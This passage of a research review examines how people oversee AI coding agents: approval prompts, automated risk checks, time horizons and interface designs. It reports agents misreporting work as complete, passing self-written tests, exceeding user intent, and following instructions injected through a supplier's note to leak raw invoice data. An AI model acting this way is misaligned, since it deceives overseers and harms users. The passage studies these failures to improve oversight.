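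Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous commands. An automated check, in which a language model judges whether an action is risky, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed level.

Adding human approval to the check would have made almost no difference. Testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constantly asking people for approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still misses 11%.

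In ordinary use, people approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness. The rejected plans show that the same users do object when they have an opinion. But plans arrive less often than prompts for single actions and describe choices that users care about, and someone may reject a plan to ask for a change rather than to prevent harm. The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans, but doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

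Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent, and it published the study when it made the automated check the default, a change that lets the agent work longer without interruption. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands and didn't list them in its account. It didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in the study, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

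Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fills part of this gap. On 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch dangerous actions in their own work. The post says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, although it compares favourably with people who click through prompts.

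The testers had little reason to be careful. The code wasn't theirs, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about permissions depended partly on the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, and the environment in which the agent was running. Approving a destructive command can be sensible in a disposable environment.

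The setting is a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because it stayed the same throughout a session. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weak because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because a model graded the harm.

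People did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. A group of 34 approved or denied each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The group blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

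Their decisions depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. There were only 18 prompts, and they described each action in ordinary language, including any recipient or amount of money. Anthropic's testers had to read technical commands, sometimes after dozens of others. An unrequested phone call is also not a dangerous command, so the rates from the two tests don't measure the same ability. Still, Yan's result suggests that people can probably make useful approval decisions. But when people approve long sequences of technical prompts, a record of approval is poor evidence that anyone reviewed the action.

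### More finished work, less understanding

How well people catch errors in a large piece of work may depend on how much of it they took part in. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company (designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists) think aloud while using a coding agent for 30 minutes. Their task, taken from a real hiring assessment, was to build a program that predicts which employees will leave.

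The instructions stated that the data didn't record which employees had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. This made room for a mistake that data scientists call *label leakage*. Suppose a program marks employees as likely leavers when their meeting hours fall, then uses meeting hours to predict who has that mark. Its predictions will be almost perfect, but only because they reproduce the rule that assigned the marks. The agent made this mistake by default, and the resulting accuracy of 90% or more looked like success.

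Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had label leakage, and none of them noticed it. Four of the 11 were among the study's experts. Two people had asked agents to criticize each other's output or compare it with the requirements. Both submitted complete notebooks, but neither found the leak.

Participants who left the implementation to the agent completed an average of 68% of the required work, compared with 27% for those who steered it themselves. However, their work was less valid, with an average score of 52% against 62%. The difference in completion is much better supported than the difference in validity, which rests on 17 notebooks. People who steered had also built less, so they had fewer chances to make errors such as label leakage, which can't occur unless a model is trained.

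The clearest drawback of delegating was that participants understood their programs less well. Those who had kept more control were better able to explain afterwards what their program predicted and which data it used. One designer handed in a complete notebook but could answer none of the questions, while a data scientist answered all of them but had finished only an eighth of the work. The time limit must have worsened this trade-off, since job applicants had several days for the same assessment.

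Expertise helped people understand the work only if they used it. Experts scored 51% on the questions and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had given the job to three subagents (agents working under the first) and ran out of time before reviewing the result. People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their work at the end, but their work was no better.

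People miss some errors even when they haven't delegated anything. In a separate exercise without AI, the same participants reviewed a prepared analysis. Most (70%) noticed that it had wrongly excluded people who didn't use a certain tool. Nobody noticed that the text described a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a negative relationship. Catching that mistake required comparing the sentence with the number.

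### Shortcuts that reviewers take

Developers who use agents every day can't examine everything this closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from one company. The developers found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They had settled on four shortcuts.

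Many developers agreed on a plan with the agent beforehand and assumed that the agent had followed it, so they could review a page of text instead of the code. This makes sense when the main risk is a wrong approach, because a plan shows the approach and is easy to change. But reviewing the plan can't reveal where the code departs from it. A plan for the refund task would have included subtracting refunds, but the code didn't subtract them. One developer complained that the agent would sometimes "go on a tangent", and when that happens the plan no longer reliably describes the work.

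Passing tests served as proof that the code was correct, and the strength of that proof depends on what the tests cover. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are wrong and every correct change passes. If the tests catch 95% of the wrong changes, about 0.6% of the changes that pass are wrong, compared with about 7% if the tests catch only 30%. At the costs used earlier, a further $30 check is worthwhile only in the second case. One developer thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That condition is hard to meet. In *Looks Fine to Me*, half of the code that passed the tests on the first attempt was wrong, because the researchers had designed the tests to miss the defects.

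Developers also skimmed the list of changed files, the function names or the agent's summary for anything odd. Skimming can catch a missing file or a function that nobody needs. It is much less likely to catch the timetable defect, where the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary also won't see a mistake that the agent didn't notice.

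The riskiest shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding they "looked legit". Reading code is weak protection against mistakes the reader wouldn't recognize. Deferring to the agent can still be reasonable if the work is easy to undo or a colleague who knows the area will review it.

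Another developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Their agreement is less reassuring if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as the models in Kaddour's experiment did when predicting success.

Developers varied their effort with the stakes, as the cost rule recommends. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. The shortcuts become dangerous when developers use them on work where the shortcuts can't reveal errors, and a developer who has never seen them fail has no obvious reason to stop using them.

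### Does using agents wear away the skill to oversee them?

This section has so far treated people's skills as fixed, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents erodes them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". (This is Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, not Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about jaggedness.) They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more routine work, its operators get less practice, but they must still step in when something unusual goes wrong.

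Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they don't measure, that poor oversight could reinforce itself through training. Developers train models partly on human approval. If tired or deskilled users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of oversight worse.

Some research links extended use of automation to weaker vigilance and analysis. An early study also found less connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model to write essays, but this may only mean that the model was doing some of the work. To show that a skill has declined, researchers have to take the AI away and then test people.

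*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate results but made them perform worse once it was removed, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

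Other results suggest the opposite. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. Access to the assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used it to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated.

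The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help did worse once the AI was no longer available, but those who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website over several years. Ordinary users who showed signs of using AI in place of practice improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite competition teams.

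These studies mostly measure whether people learn something new. They provide less evidence on whether experts lose what they already know, or whether anyone gets worse at checking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that brief experiments like these don't establish lasting skill loss. The closest evidence it cites is a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, in which people were more accurate with an AI's help, but their accuracy on new items just after using it declined over the weeks. An earlier study by Karny and colleagues found neither a loss nor a gain after the help ended.

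Much of the evidence that people oversee agents badly shows tired attention rather than lost skill. A tester who refuses fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts may do better after a night's sleep, and a developer who skims code may still be able to read it properly. Organizations can respond to tired attention with fewer prompts or shorter sessions, but lost skill would take much longer to restore.

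Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent asks people to authorize actions over many steps, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second round of *Looks Fine to Me* gives the objection some support, because participants caught more silent defects after researchers showed them what they had missed. But at work, a silent defect may surface months later or never, so people can keep using a poor check without learning that it misses defects.

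That study also found no sign that using agents had made people worse at overseeing them. Participants with more experience of agents caught about as many defects as those with less. But the study had only 36 participants and relied on their own reports of their experience, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

The argument is strongest for beginners. Skilled programmers caught more silent defects, so anything that stops people from becoming skilled will leave fewer who can catch them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that junior engineers who rely on AI may never develop the skills they need to check its code. Someone who has delegated from the start may have little of the unaided experience that experts can still draw on.

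## Why are long autonomous tasks harder to delegate well?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) if errors are independent and every step has to be right. Someone who has watched it do single steps will have seen very few errors and will probably expect a much higher success rate.

Real work doesn't divide neatly into steps, so researchers measure length by human working time instead. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours that a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work. The time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a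 task of length t is

2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would complete 25% of 20-hour tasks. Its success rate would be at least 80% only on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, and at least 99% only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. With the costs used earlier, a $30 check is worthwhile once the chance of being right falls below about 98%. A user of this agent should therefore check any task longer than about 16 minutes, even though "a 10-hour horizon" may suggest that the agent can be trusted with a day's work.

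### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord based the formula on data from METR, the evaluator that introduced time horizons. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

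OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks also fit the constant-failure-rate formula badly, because success fell more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. Squaring October's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks gives 21% for tasks twice as long, but the agents completed 35%. The same calculation for March gives 5%, but they completed 13%. This isn't a clean test, since OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate.

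Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

2^(−(t/T)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as a task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. These estimates persuaded Ord to drop the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the agent's horizon, as in this example of an agent with a 10-hour horizon.

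| Length of task | Chance of success, constant failure rate | Chance of success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 1 hour | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6.3% | 20.3% |

With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks from about 9 minutes to about 31 seconds. That figure depends on the choice of curve. The type METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it makes the 99% horizon 20 times longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. So nobody has measured how long a task can be before an agent's reliability falls below the level at which many users would stop checking its work.

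### Do agents get steadier as they work?

Hamilton took the low values of k to mean that an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. A user who believed this might supervise a run less closely once it had gone well for an hour. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't support Hamilton's conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape.

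Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks, with a half-life of 2 hours on half of them and 20 hours on the rest. It will succeed on 72% of two-hour tasks and 25% of 20-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the 72% figure would predict less than 4% success on 20-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it stays constant within each task.

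METR's repeated runs show that an agent's reliability can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR tested GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all end the same way for only about 3% of tasks. A user who could recognize the tasks on which the agent always succeeds would therefore do far better by delegating those than the 50% figure suggests. Rerunning a failed task helps only if the agent's results on that task vary.

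### Errors that agents fix and errors they build on

Multiplying the chances for each step also assumes that any error ruins the task. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors, it will complete 100 steps correctly 90% of the time instead of 37%. METR's original paper found that, in failed runs, a newer model was much better than GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. When errors cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs are also error-free.

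An agent can repair only the errors it notices. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. They finished fewer than two in five chains without missing a request or breaking something that had worked. If errors were independent, an agent would need to get about 95.5% of requests right to finish 40% of the chains without an error.

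Performance fell as the chains went on because agents built on mistakes they hadn't noticed, not because they became worse at programming. When someone had verified the earlier code, agents could build on it nearly as well as on human code. But when asked to review work themselves, they could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. Telling an agent once that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, while starting afresh without that information did not.

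A step can also become harder just because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model had to multiply the previous result by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, so both began with the same 24 calculations. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

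On Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, and being asked for more steps seemed to matter little. These are small models doing an artificial exercise without tools, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about leading agents. But it is a reason not to estimate an agent's accuracy on a long task by multiplying out its accuracy on short ones. That estimate could be too optimistic even if the agent's errors were independent.

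### How much do measured horizons tell a user?

Published horizons are much less precise than the formulas that use them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the failure rate is constant, that interval means its 80% horizon could be anywhere from 1.7 to 21 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used through the summer.

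METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if these estimates were off by as much as people's times typically differ, agents' time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed, so the data are better evidence of progress than of what any agent can do today.

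How long a task takes a person is an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Someone who moves from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks may notice little loss of reliability and expect the same when moving to 5-hour tasks, although difficulty increases much more over that range.

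METR also points out that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Task lengths are based on how long skilled people new to the problem took, so a "two-hour task" may take an experienced employee much less time. In METR's follow-up work, agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

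METR's evaluators warn in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

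Other evidence also suggests that models do worse at real work than on benchmarks. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) calculated that 80% horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times those in Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the horizons of recent models from a general index of capability, and companies count success differently from METR. Even if the ratios were several times too large, a user who planned around the benchmark would delegate tasks that are far too long.

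### Choices that nobody sees

A long task usually mixes several kinds of work. Suppose a task has ten parts. The agent gets nine of them right 99.9% of the time each, but the tenth, reading a chart, only 70% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 69% of the time. If a person read the chart, the agent would complete the rest correctly 99% of the time. A user who gives an assistant one request at a time can hold back the one about the chart, but a user who delegates the whole task to an agent may not know that it includes a chart.

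Early choices also shape the work that follows. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who asks an agent why a prompting technique helps on some tests and not others. By the next morning, the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. The researcher can't interpret the findings without knowing about both choices, and neither is an error that a test would catch.

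Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who used agents daily or almost daily, and all had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. Two had runs that could last more than 19 hours, and each needed at least two hours afterwards to make sense of the results. Another, whose runs took half an hour at most, still needed 30 minutes to an hour. Asking the agent for an explanation helped only partly, because people first had to know which decision to ask about.

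Watching the agent work may not help much either, because its searches can reveal little about what it will recommend. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents researched the same question for two versions of a user who differed in one relevant fact. Liu and colleagues scored how clearly the agents' behaviour reflected that fact, with 1 meaning every pair differed in the expected direction and 0 meaning no overall difference. The search requests scored 0.15 and the final recommendations 0.83. Of the 28 pairs whose searches showed no difference and whose recommendations were clear enough to classify, 27 had recommendations that differed as expected.

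Agents should tailor their advice to the user, so the difference isn't a fault. But if an agent had misunderstood the fact, its searches would probably have shown little sign of it. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, and the language models that judged the reports could classify the recommendations in only 63% of pairs.

Users also learn less about where an agent is reliable when they delegate long tasks. Someone who delegates 15-minute tasks might see 20 results a day, while someone who delegates day-long tasks sees one. A failed short task points to a particular kind of work, but after a failed day-long run the user has to find out which of many kinds went wrong, and by then the mistake may be hours old.

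### When the final report is wrong

Most users learn what happened during a run from the agent's own final report. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can keep building on their own code and examined 2,157 of these reports. After successful steps, agents reported completion without mentioning any shortcoming 73% of the time. After failed steps, the rate was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82% for Grok 4.7.

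How much a user can learn from a clean report therefore depends on the agent. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 57% of steps and Grok 4.7 on 14%. If both gave clean reports after 73% of their successes, a clean report from Opus 5.5 would raise the chance that the step had succeeded from 57% to 79%. A clean report from Grok 4.7 would leave the chance almost unchanged, at about 13% compared with 14%.

Few of the failing agents had run out of time. For six of the models, the typical failed step used only 24% to 37% of the time allowed. Agents tended to stop once their work passed the tests they had been given or had written themselves. An agent that misunderstood the request can write a test that contains the same misunderstanding, pass it, and mistakenly report success. Agents similarly overrate their chances of success when asked to predict them.

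False reports are also common in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, using a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

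In nine out of ten episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Few episodes (9.3%) had a visible resolution, and in 91.5% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back. The 91.5% figure understates how often agents correct themselves, because the data include only episodes in which a developer complained. They omit errors that agents fixed on their own and false reports that developers believed. The study therefore shows that developers often discover that a final report is wrong, but it can't show how often final reports are wrong.

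Misreporting also grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports may not have become more frequent. When Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and agents run from a command line, the rise was too small to rule out chance. People tend to delegate broader tasks to command-line agents, and the two settings differed more clearly in how often damage reached systems outside the project. This happened in 7.8% of the command-line episodes that caused damage, compared with 1.6% of those in editors.

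### Do experienced users watch less, or watch better?

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Its main findings appear in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Over three months, the longest stretches of work without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops.)

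Anthropic's explanation is that people learn to monitor selectively. They stop approving every action, let the agent work, and step in when something looks wrong. If this is right, experience improves their reliance on the agent because they focus their attention where it is needed.

The same figures could also arise if users switch to automatic approval out of fatigue rather than well-founded trust. Anthropic's engineers have written that repeated approval prompts lead people to stop paying close attention, and that some users turn the prompts off to escape them. Interruptions would rise in either case, because a user who no longer sees prompts can only object during a turn by interrupting. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users at the start, or may attempt harder work.

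An interruption rate can't distinguish between these accounts, because a selective user and an inattentive one can interrupt equally often. Suppose 10 of every 100 turns go wrong and two users each interrupt nine turns. The selective user interrupts eight bad turns and one good one, while the inattentive user interrupts at random and catches, on average, fewer than one bad turn.

The interruption rate is also weak evidence about long runs. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a set of notes on the study, explains that the 45-minute figure is the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. Nearly all the interruptions must have come in turns short enough for someone to watch, and people may behave quite differently when they leave an agent to work unattended.

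To tell whether users are being selective or complacent, researchers would need to know which turns were going wrong and whether users interrupted them. They would have to follow the same people over time, separate short turns from long ones, and compare tasks with similar risks. They could also plant harmless errors, or observe users after an update makes the agent worse at one kind of work. Selective users would start interrupting that work more often, while complacent users would interrupt it about as often as before.

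Until someone collects such data, the rise in interruptions is modest evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention, but it isn't evidence that they catch more of the problems that matter. In Anthropic's later test with planted commands, people refused fewer dangerous ones as they saw more prompts. Users may well become worse at reading routine prompts and better at noticing obvious problems.

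Anthropic also concluded that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. In a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it compares its figures with a five-hour time horizon from METR, while noting that METR measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent runs. But some of that restraint may be sensible caution, because an agent with a five-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. If the horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter, it covers only tasks that take a human about an hour, and agents often finish those in much less than an hour.

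### Checks before and after a run

Users seem to find supervising an agent during a run the least satisfying part of delegation. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model labelled what each writer cared about, which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer got it.

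Posts about what the agent delivered were mostly positive. In posts about whether the task got done, 68% of writers got what they cared about, compared with 35% in posts about a drain on money or other resources and 11% in posts about a risk to data or systems. Posts about the effort of supervising were mostly negative, whatever the writer valued. But 68% of posts about approval points, where the agent had to ask before going on, were positive, compared with 55% of all posts. People seem to prefer having a say at fixed points to keeping watch.

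Ma and colleagues found that users' concerns centered on the conditions they set for a run, such as how much the agent could spend, what it could access and when it had to ask the user. Users can settle these before the run starts, and a limit on access or spending works even if the user stops paying attention. After the run, the user can test the result. During the run, however, an agent may edit files, run tests and save the changes under the user's name, with few points where anyone could step in.

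Checks at the start or end of a run can still fail. One user set an alert for when the agent's input passed 40,000 tokens, but still couldn't keep consumption down. An alert only helps if somebody responds during the run, whereas a hard limit would have stopped the agent. Another user complained that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", leaving a placeholder where the work should be. A run that achieved nothing can look just like a successful one, so a final check has to test the result itself.

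The evidence that checks work better at the start and end is indirect. Ma and colleagues counted satisfied and dissatisfied posts rather than errors caught, and people who post about supervising an agent often have a particular reason to, so they may not be typical users. But the earlier findings also suggest that checks in the middle are less useful, because users struggle to reconstruct decisions made partway through a run and can tell little from an agent's searches about where it will end up.

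When a long task is split into shorter runs, the user has to start and check more of them, but less work is lost when one fails. An agent with a 10-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour task. If the user reruns the whole task until the result passes a perfect check, the agent will need two attempts on average, or 20 hours' worth of work. If its failure rate is constant, it has an 87% chance of completing a two-hour piece, so doing the task in five such pieces takes about 11.5 hours' worth of work on average. The user then makes nearly six checks instead of two, though each covers less work.

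The finding that agents build well on verified code supports splitting a long task into pieces and checking each one, provided the checks are reliable. If a check misses an error, the next piece is built on it. Some tasks can't be split this way. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals new problems, so nobody can define the pieces at the start.

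## Which designs bring reliance closer to reliability?

A design that makes people reject half of everything an agent produces will halve their over-reliance, but they will also reject half of the agent's good work. A better design makes people reject more of the bad work while still accepting nearly all of the good. To distinguish these designs, an experiment has to include both good and bad work and report how often people accepted each. Only some experiments on newer designs do this.

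### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing features make people do some of their own thinking before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from aviation and medicine. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice and found that it reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. People tended to find the most effective versions frustrating.

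That experiment concerned single recommendations, whereas an agent often proposes a plan with many steps. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on such plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks and an assistant that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, and another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither.

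The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Combining the two exercises didn't help further and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, though, so a company that chose between the designs by asking its users would pick the less effective one. The questions about assumptions may have worked better because a reader can compare an assumption directly with the original request, while a what-if question concerns a plan that nobody intends to carry out.

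People can over-rely less without becoming more selective. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study, who had to work out an unstated answer themselves, followed less wrong advice but also seemed to follow less right advice. Forcing is more likely to make people selective when it directs them to something they can check, as the questions about assumptions do, than when it only slows them down.

### Approval requests that show consequences

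An approval prompt usually describes only the agent's next action, which can look harmless even when it completes something the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

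Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting such requests:

- The conventional prompt gives a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt adds the exact instructions that the agent will send to its tool.
- The log adds the user's original instructions and everything the agent has done, in time order.
- The consequence view contains the same facts as the log but arranges them around the effect of the pending action. In the invoice example, it quotes the user's restriction, states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and highlights the steps that support this. Reviewers still have to decide whether the action breaks the rule.

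Eighty volunteers, 20 for each interface, made 12 decisions each, or 960 in all. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
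| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The drop in approvals was mostly selective. Legitimate approvals fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%. If people had become more reluctant to approve anything, legitimate approvals would have fallen by the same proportion as unsafe ones, to about 40%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Compared with the conventional prompt, the log reduced unsafe approvals by 27 and the consequence view reduced them by 37. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence view lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the consequence view.

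Unsafe requests are far rarer in ordinary work. If one request in 100 were unsafe and reviewers kept the same approval rates, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence view would stop about three more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests. Reviewers would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and, going by the median times, spend nearly five more hours. That is about 19 wrongly refused requests and an hour and a half of reviewing for each extra unsafe action stopped. This could be well worth it for payments or customer records, but not when the agent is only reading a file. Reviewers who almost never saw an unsafe request would probably also become less attentive.

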